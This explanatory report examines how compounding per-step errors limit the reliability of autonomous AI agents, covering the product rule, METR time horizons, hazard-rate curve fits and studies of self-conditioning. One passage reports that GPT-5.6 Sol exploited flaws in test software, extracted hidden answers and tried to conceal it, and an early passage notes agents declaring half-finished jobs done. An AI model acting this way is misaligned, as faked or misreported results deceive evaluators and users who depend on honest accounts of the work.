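# How compounding errors limit the use of autonomous AI agents by companies and criminals

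## Why small errors matter in long chains of actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from text and writes its output piece by piece. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment system. To fix a bug, an agent might search the code, open several files, change two of them, run the tests, read the error messages and change one file again. A chatbot given the same request would only suggest how to fix the bug.

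Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. Fortune (2025) reported that some reserve it for fully autonomous systems, while others apply it to software that follows a predefined workflow. The difference affects reliability, because an agent that chooses its own actions may need ten on one attempt and sixty on the next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, separates the model from its "harness", the software around it that runs the tools, stores information and handles retries. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so an error rate describes the model and harness together.

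A step is one action or decision by the agent, such as calling a tool or editing a file. The per-step error rate is the chance that a step goes wrong in a way that matters to the task. Paying the wrong account counts as an error, but misspelling a search that still finds the right page does not. Long tasks have many steps, and therefore many chances for such an error. Chen and colleagues describe models that can solve research-level problems in one go but, over a task lasting hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done.

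### The basic rule

Suppose that a task takes *n* steps and that all of them must succeed. The chance of success is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, times the chance that the third succeeds given the first two, and so on. If every one of those chances equals *p*, whatever came before, the product is simply

P(task succeeds) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*n*

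With a per-step error rate of *e* = 1 − *p*, the same formula reads (1 − *e*)^*n*.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a five-step task 77% of the time, a ten-step task 60% of the time, and a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls more slowly, but it still drops below one half at the 69th step. For a small error rate *e* per step, the chance of success reaches one half after about 0.69/*e* steps (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so halving the error rate doubles the length of chain that an agent can finish half the time.

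| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The formula can also be used to calculate how reliable each step must be. For a task of 100 steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, which allows roughly one error in 10,000 steps. As a rule of thumb, the tolerable error rate per step is the tolerable failure rate for the whole task divided by the number of steps.

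*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for chains of reasoning in which a check accepts or rejects each step. To guarantee a failure rate of at most δ over *N* steps, the share of wrong results among the accepted ones must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*). The proof requires only a limit on the error rate at each step, given that everything before it was right, so the steps need not be independent. The paper presents the threshold as a worst-case guarantee, and a system that can repair its errors may tolerate a higher share of wrong results.

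### From missiles to language models

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten V-1s, German flying bombs of the Second World War, all exploded on the launching pad or came down in the English Channel, although their makers had tried to use high-quality parts. In their account, Robert Lusser, a mathematician brought in as a consultant, explained the failures with what engineers now call Lusser's law, or the product rule. If a system works only when every component works, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities.

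In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) calculated that an American missile that depends on fifty components, each working 99% of the time, would work 60% of the time. With 300 such components, it would work 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated that fifty components would need an average reliability of 99.9% to keep the failure rate to 5%, which was about the rate of aborted flights that people accepted in piloted aircraft. Unlike missiles, aircraft had standby equipment and a copilot, so one failure did not necessarily end the flight.

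Lusser himself applied the rule too broadly. In The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, the journalist Reid Collins recalls a mid-1950s interview in which Lusser, then head of reliability at the American rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama, declared that "man can never go to the moon" because too many things could go wrong. Astronauts landed there in 1969. The multiplication was sound, but Lusser could not use it to predict how much engineers would improve the reliability of each part or how many backups they would add. Carhart's history of the V-2 rocket had already described such an improvement. Only two of the first eighteen V-2s worked. Engineers made some 62,000 changes during production, and the V-2s that Germany fired in the war worked 75% to 80% of the time.

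Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, brought the rule into the debate about AI. Standard language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slide did not state an assumption that errors are independent, either at MIT or when LeCun showed it again at Harvard in the 2024 version of *Objective-Driven AI*. By September 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, LeCun had added the words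 "assuming independence of errors".

Taken literally, the argument overstates how often long answers fail. At a 1% error rate per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens (a page or two) would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points to long, coherent outputs and to models that routinely revise earlier parts of their text. It argues that a small fraction of "key tokens" accounts for most of the risk, so counting every token exaggerates the number of chances to fail. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected more simply that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can rise and then fall.

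A defender of LeCun could argue that *e* is much smaller than 1%. The formula could then still be right, but if *e* is small enough, the collapse comes only at lengths that nobody needs, and the forecast fails. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, rightly says that the algebra is valid and that the dispute is over whether real systems meet its assumptions. Miranda proposes testing whether success at different lengths fits the formula better than it fits a process that can go wrong and then recover.

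More recently, LeCun said at Brown University (2026) that almost no agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called "a very bad way to produce an action". Steps differ from tokens in ways that can make errors either less or more harmful. One step may contain hundreds of tokens, most of which could vary without harm, and after each step the agent sees a result that may reveal a mistake. But an action can also do damage that no later text will undo. An article from Duke University (2026) says that a small error produces a typo in conversation but can delete a database in an agent's work.

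### What the rule assumes

Using *p*^*n* to forecast an agent's chance of success assumes that every step is necessary, that errors are independent, and that no error is repaired.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that every step is necessary. A missile needs both its motor and its guidance system to work on the same flight, but an agent that opens ten files in search of a bug may need only one of them, and the other nine just take some time. If the outcome of a 100-action run depends on only 30 of the actions, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of success is 0.99^30, or 74%, instead of 0.99^100, or 37%. Estimates based on the number of lines in an agent's log therefore tend to predict too much failure. Some tasks do come close to a true chain, such as moving money between accounts, where each transfer must be right.

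Errors are independent when an error at one step does not change the chance of error at the others. Often, though, a single cause spoils several steps together. PTC's *Product Rule*, a guide for reliability engineers, gives the example of two equally strong parts that suffer the same shock in transport, where a load that breaks one will probably break the other. If both parts must work, the pair is then more reliable than the product rule predicts, because the parts tend to fail together. In a task of twenty steps, each with a 5% error rate, 36% of runs are error-free if the errors are independent. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% are error-free. If every run contains exactly one error, no run is error-free. The average error rate per step is the same in all three cases, so it is not enough to determine the task's success rate.

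An agent's errors might share a cause, such as a misread instruction or an early mistake that later steps build on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the second mechanism in text, where everything a model writes after an error depends on a corrupted beginning. This makes no difference under the strict rule, because the task has already failed at the first error. It matters when a task can survive errors, because the agent's later behaviour then determines whether it recovers.

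Agents differ most from missiles in their ability to repair errors. A missile that loses its guidance in flight is lost, but an agent whose edit breaks a test can read the failure message and try again. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps over a 100-step task, and notices and fixes half of those errors before they do harm. Its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.5%, and its chance of success rises from 37% to 61%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, its chance of success is 90%. Without repair, reaching 90% would require a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

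### The figures in circulation

Two error rates recur in articles about agents, 1% per action and 20% per action. Neither is a measurement of current agents.

The 1% figure comes from a model by Patronus AI in which an agent errs on one step in a hundred. The product rule then gives a 63% chance of at least one error by the hundredth step. Patronus AI's news page also lists a VentureBeat headline with the claim that agents "fail 63% of the time on complex tasks". That number matches the result of the calculation, 1 − 0.99^100, though a reader could easily take it for a test result. Patronus AI sells environments for testing and training agents, so it has something to gain from alarm about their errors.

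The 20% figure began as an executive's estimate of how often an AI system gets an action wrong, and it has since become a common example. *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, a July 2025 article by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, shows that a model that is 80% reliable at each step has a 33% chance of completing five steps correctly. It therefore fails 67% of the time, which the article rounds to "70% of the time".

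Both figures could be true of the same agent. An agent that errs on 1% of small actions, such as single clicks or commands, will err on about 20% of larger steps that each consist of 22 such actions. A per-step error rate means little without a definition of a step, and people who repeat these two figures seldom give one. Evidence about current agents has to come from measuring their success on whole tasks of different lengths.

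### From arithmetic to trust

Many writers use the rule to explain how people use agents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, writes in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that many steps mean "multiple chances for error", and that the system will eventually go wrong. The firm Oliver Wyman argues that for most processes, anything below 99% reliability means checking every output, which uses up the savings. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) likewise thought that agents suit simple work that tolerates errors, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting titbits, but must be much more reliable for work critical to a company.

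Crimes can also require long chains of actions. To steal data from a company, a human intruder or an unattended AI agent would have to find a weakness, get in, move from one machine to another, locate something valuable and get it out without setting off an alarm.

This report examines the claim that compounding errors determine when people, both lawful users and criminals, trust agents with unsupervised use. Unsupervised use means letting an agent finish a task and its consequences take effect without a person reviewing the work first. If the claim is right, both groups should keep agents on short or supervised tasks while per-step error rates are high. They should then change their habits rather suddenly as those rates fall, because a drop from 1% to 0.1% takes a 100-step task from failing most of the time to succeeding nine times in ten.

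## How success falls as tasks get longer

Under the product rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks should finish a quarter of two-hour ones. Testing this requires results from the same agent on tasks of many lengths, and most such results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, so it does not have to decide what counts as a step.

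### Measuring a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which its chance of success is 80%.

To measure how long its tasks are, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When a task has no usable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation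 and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in early 2026. The suite's tasks range from a second's work to about 30 hours, and include writing a function and training a classifier.

Each agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

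P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls around that point. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Solving it for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% horizon the term in brackets is 1/4, and for a 99% horizon it is 1/99. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 1. A year later, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. The newer model had much longer horizons at both levels, but its curve was flatter, so a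 user who wanted 80% reliability had to limit tasks to about a tenth of the 50% horizon, compared with a quarter for the older model.

### What a horizon does not mean

A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It measures difficulty by the time a task takes people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon often covers less than two hours of that employee's work.

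METR's tasks come with clear instructions, involve no colleagues or customers, and end in a result that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a ten-hour horizon in software corresponds to 6 to 15 minutes for visual computer use.

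METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task. Errors do not compound across these problems, because a wrong answer to one does not affect the rest.

An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all fails. The expected share was about 60% if only task length and model mattered and each run were independent. Much of an agent's failure rate at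 a given length therefore reflects which tasks it can do, and less of it reflects bad luck in a particular run. A company that learns which tasks GPT-5 can and cannot do reliably could reasonably trust it with some two-hour jobs and never with others.

### A constant risk of failure

METR's curve describes the results without explaining them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation with only one parameter. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant: for every minute that a person would need, the agent runs the same risk of failing. The chance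 of success then decays as radioactive atoms do, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*50)

where *T*50 is the 50% horizon. This is the product rule again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. It has the convenient property that nobody needs to know how a task divides into parts. A 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as one of 20 minutes followed by forty of one minute.

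The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't reliably finish a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve was simpler than the log-logistic one and fitted METR's data about as well. He thought the fit was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

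The model fit people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed subtasks, or that the human curve may combine results from strong and weak participants. In the second case, the weak participants fail early and the strong ones remain, so the average hazard falls even though no individual's does.

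### A risk that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard was really constant by fitting a Weibull distribution, the next simplest model in survival analysis. It adds a shape parameter, *k*:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*50)^*k*)

When *k* = 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard rises as a task goes on if *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.6, the risk per minute at the 100th minute is about 40% of the risk at the tenth. An agent with this *k* that completes half of ten-hour tasks completes 35% of twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

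In Hamilton's fits, *k* was below 1 for people and for every model. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Larger and better models had much lower hazards overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value. Hamilton took the gap to suggest that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas agents keep failing at a higher background rate. Hamilton also warned against relying on these estimates, because the data are sparse and the curve's two parameters are hard to separate.

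Ord gave up the constant hazard within two weeks. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, and he gave its typical value for agents as about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. METR's own curve had already implied a falling hazard, because the hazard of a log-logistic curve falls with length whenever *β* is 1 or less.

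METR records whether an agent passes or fails each whole task, not when the agent went wrong. A hazard that falls from short tasks to long ones therefore does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a single run goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. The cause does not matter for forecasting success at a given length. Compared with the product rule, a *k* below 1 predicts higher success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lower success on much shorter ones. The lower success on short tasks matters more for unsupervised use, because people are likely to begin by handing over tasks that look comfortably short.

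### The same agent under four curves

The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The curves agree at that point by construction but differ elsewhere. The two values of *β* are those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
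| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 1 | 2.5 hours | 67 minutes | 6 minutes | 20% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.6 | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 17 seconds | 30% |

The longest estimate is about three times the shortest at 80% reliability and about thirty times the shortest at 99%. With a constant hazard, someone who needs 99% reliability could give this agent a job that takes a person nine minutes, such as a small, well-defined code change. Under the Weibull curve, they could only give it jobs that take a person half a minute or less.

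The parameters *k* and *β* measure different things, even though the figures for *k* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.6 look close. Around the 50% point, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 is as steep as a log-logistic curve with *β* = 0.83. That log-logistic curve has a 99% horizon of 2.4 minutes, nearly five times the Weibull's. The gap can be wider when both curves are fitted to real results. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

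### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The results don't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve fits better. Hamilton compared the two on 14 models, and each fit better on seven. They also did about equally well when METR predicted the results on each family of similar tasks from the results on the other families. The curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80%, the range that provides most of the information. METR also fitted several curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected each for errors in the human times. The resulting 80% horizons all lay between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, so the choice of curve hardly matters at that success rate.

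Reliability of 99% is hard to measure because there are too few failures to count. Even if a model passed all 228 tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, treating the tasks as independent, so the result would not establish 99% reliability. A 99% horizon also concerns only tasks of about one length, and the suite contains only a handful of those. Running each task more often would help little, since repeated runs on one task so often end the same way. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another.

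Agents occasionally fail short tasks that should be trivial for them, and these few failures have an outsized effect on the fit because the log-logistic curve can accommodate them only by becoming flatter everywhere. METR showed this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% however short the task, by analogy with people, who fail perhaps one trivial task in 100 or 200. It predicts unseen results about as well as the standard curve. If this curve is right, the agent has no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate never gets that high on tasks of any length.

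The human curve shows why these extrapolations shouldn't be taken literally. For a person with a 50% horizon of ten hours and Hamilton's *k* of 0.37, the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds. Skilled people can plainly do some longer tasks with 99% reliability. The formula fits tasks that take minutes or hours, but nothing supports extending it to much shorter ones, and there is no reason to think it is more accurate for agents.

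A smooth curve may be the wrong shape even within the measured range. Nguyen and Fithian fitted flexible curves to how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. These curves predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures they used, though mainly because of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A constant hazard cannot produce this plateau, because an agent with a half-life of ten minutes should pass 87% of two-minute tasks but only 13% of thirty-minute ones. Human time is evidently a rough proxy for the number of chances to fail, and a nearly useless one between 2 and 30 minutes.

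METR reports no 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before seeing any data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This makes unsupervised use hard to predict, since much of it needs at least 99% reliability. The 80% horizon can be measured and helps estimate how often a supervised agent will save its user some work, but it is much less useful for judging when the agent can work unsupervised. A company that repeats a short task thousands of times can count the failures instead of relying on a curve, but few long tasks recur that often in the same form.

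### Horizons in 2026

METR's measurements changed a good deal during 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because METR revised the test. Early in the year it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of those 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The revision changed the results for existing models, raising GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowering the original GPT-4's from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because newer models moved up and older ones down, the trend became steeper. The doubling time of the longest horizons fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, but stayed at about seven months over the whole period from 2019.

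In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve a little too flat and so inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was still very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. She still did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because so few tasks were hard enough to challenge the model. The estimate drops to about 7 hours without the tasks METR has made public. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and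 warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Errors in the human times also make horizons uncertain, and correcting for them can lower or raise the estimates. METR's analysis suggests that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who attempted tasks and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, and this raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person and another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so the pace of improvement is more certain than the horizon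 of any one model.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

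Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR normally counts such runs as failures, which would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6. That rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to use the agent, because a faked result is worthless and may do harm if nobody notices. But it may be too strict as a measure of what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR regarded none of the figures as reliable. The episode shows that every curve in this section depends on the assumption that a pass means the agent did the work.

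METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added tasks much longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

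The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers, so time horizons measured on such tasks probably overstate how long an agent can be trusted with work that is hard to check.

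No one knows how far the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from before the November update, fitted four different growth curves to METR's results equally well. Two of them gave date ranges for when horizons would reach 125 years, which together span mid-2028 to late 2033.

The pace of improvement allows a rough estimate of how far the 99% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon. When the 50% horizon reaches a working week of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant hazard, and about 2 minutes under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. If horizons at every level keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours 22 months later in the first case and about three years later in the second. In 2025, Ord put the same lag at about four years, assuming a doubling time of seven months and a constant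 hazard. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape, as Hamilton found it had while models improved. If developers could eliminate the occasional failures on easy tasks, the 99% horizon would reach a working week sooner, even if the 50% horizon did not change.

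## What happens after an agent's first mistake

An agent usually keeps working after its first error, although the product rule treats that error as the end of the task. The agent's chance of finishing depends on whether the first error makes others more likely and whether the agent corrects it in time.

### How a model's own errors mislead it

Before each step, a model receives its context, which consists of the instructions and a record of what the agent has done so far, including any mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reading those mistakes leads the model to make new ones.

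Most long tasks mix planning with carrying out the plan, so a failure could come from either. Sinha and colleagues removed the planning. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong. For example, if the model had reported 40 instead of 30 and the next word was worth 5, 45 counted as correct.

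The first tests covered models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

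Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this fall. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the invented answers were all correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they called self-conditioning. Their explanation is that developers train language models largely to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

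Larger models also became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. When their history contained no errors, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they apparently worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six words at once, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time,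 reached 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy.

It is unclear how far this protection extends to agents. A model can ignore a wrong sum and add the numbers again, but an agent that has deleted a file or emailed the wrong person has to deal with the result. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including an online shopping task, but the models they tested are now more than a year old.

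Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it matters only for tasks that can still succeed after one. In those tasks, an agent that keeps making errors is less likely to recover.

Agents that do more practical work show similar signs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites results from an early coding agent built on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That gap does not prove that one failure caused the next, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both times. The paper also cites a study by Wilson Lee that compared repeated runs by the same model on the same task. After an agent made a tool call that departed from the usual route, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. Differences between tasks cannot explain this result, so it is better evidence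 that errors within a run are correlated, meaning that one makes another more likely.

### Do agents get worse as runs go on?

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks of controlled length, such as tracking several account balances, and analysed 10,664 runs. In the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. This looks like self-conditioning, but Mittal does not define accuracy per step. If one wrong balance made all later balances count as wrong, accuracy would fall even if the model made no new errors.

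Another of Mittal's results avoids this problem. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at every hop to find the next link. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-hop chains. If its risk of failure had been the same at every hop, it would have completed 76% of sixteen-hop chains, but it completed 13%. DeepSeek-V3 completed 67% of eight-hop chains and 27% of sixteen-hop chains, compared with the 45% expected from a constant risk. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 15 runs at each length, so the results are noisy. Qwen2.5-7B did better on sixteen hops than on four. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small or old by 2026 standards.

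Mittal then tested whether long contexts caused the failures by shortening the history that the models could see. Success fell faster with task length than it had with the full history. Sinha and colleagues had found that deleting history helped. The two results are compatible because a shorter history contains fewer bad examples but may also lack the information that a model needs to notice and correct a wrong balance.

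The largest of the 2026 studies gives weaker evidence of a decline within runs. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and ran each model three times on each task.

| Human time for the task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
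| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues argue that correlated errors made success fall faster than the product rule predicts. They compare two models' results with the rule, assuming that the 5-to-30-minute tasks are about twice as long as the shortest ones and the next group about four times as long. By the same calculation, six of the ten models did worse than the rule predicts on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, but eight did better on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, which implies 74% on tasks four times as long, but it passed 84.8%.

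Harder tasks probably explain some of the decline. GLM-4.5 Air did not complete the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlated errors, but a harder first part would explain it at least as well. They also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which may have added failures on long tasks.

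The time a task takes a person was a poor guide to how much work it required of the agents. On software tasks, the average score for partly or fully completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

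Khanal and colleagues also report "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent, in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks. Their measure flags an agent when its tool calls become more varied and include at least four different tools within five calls. A competent agent could easily do that, which may be why two of the most successful models had the most meltdowns. An agent that repeats one useless call forever would not be flagged.

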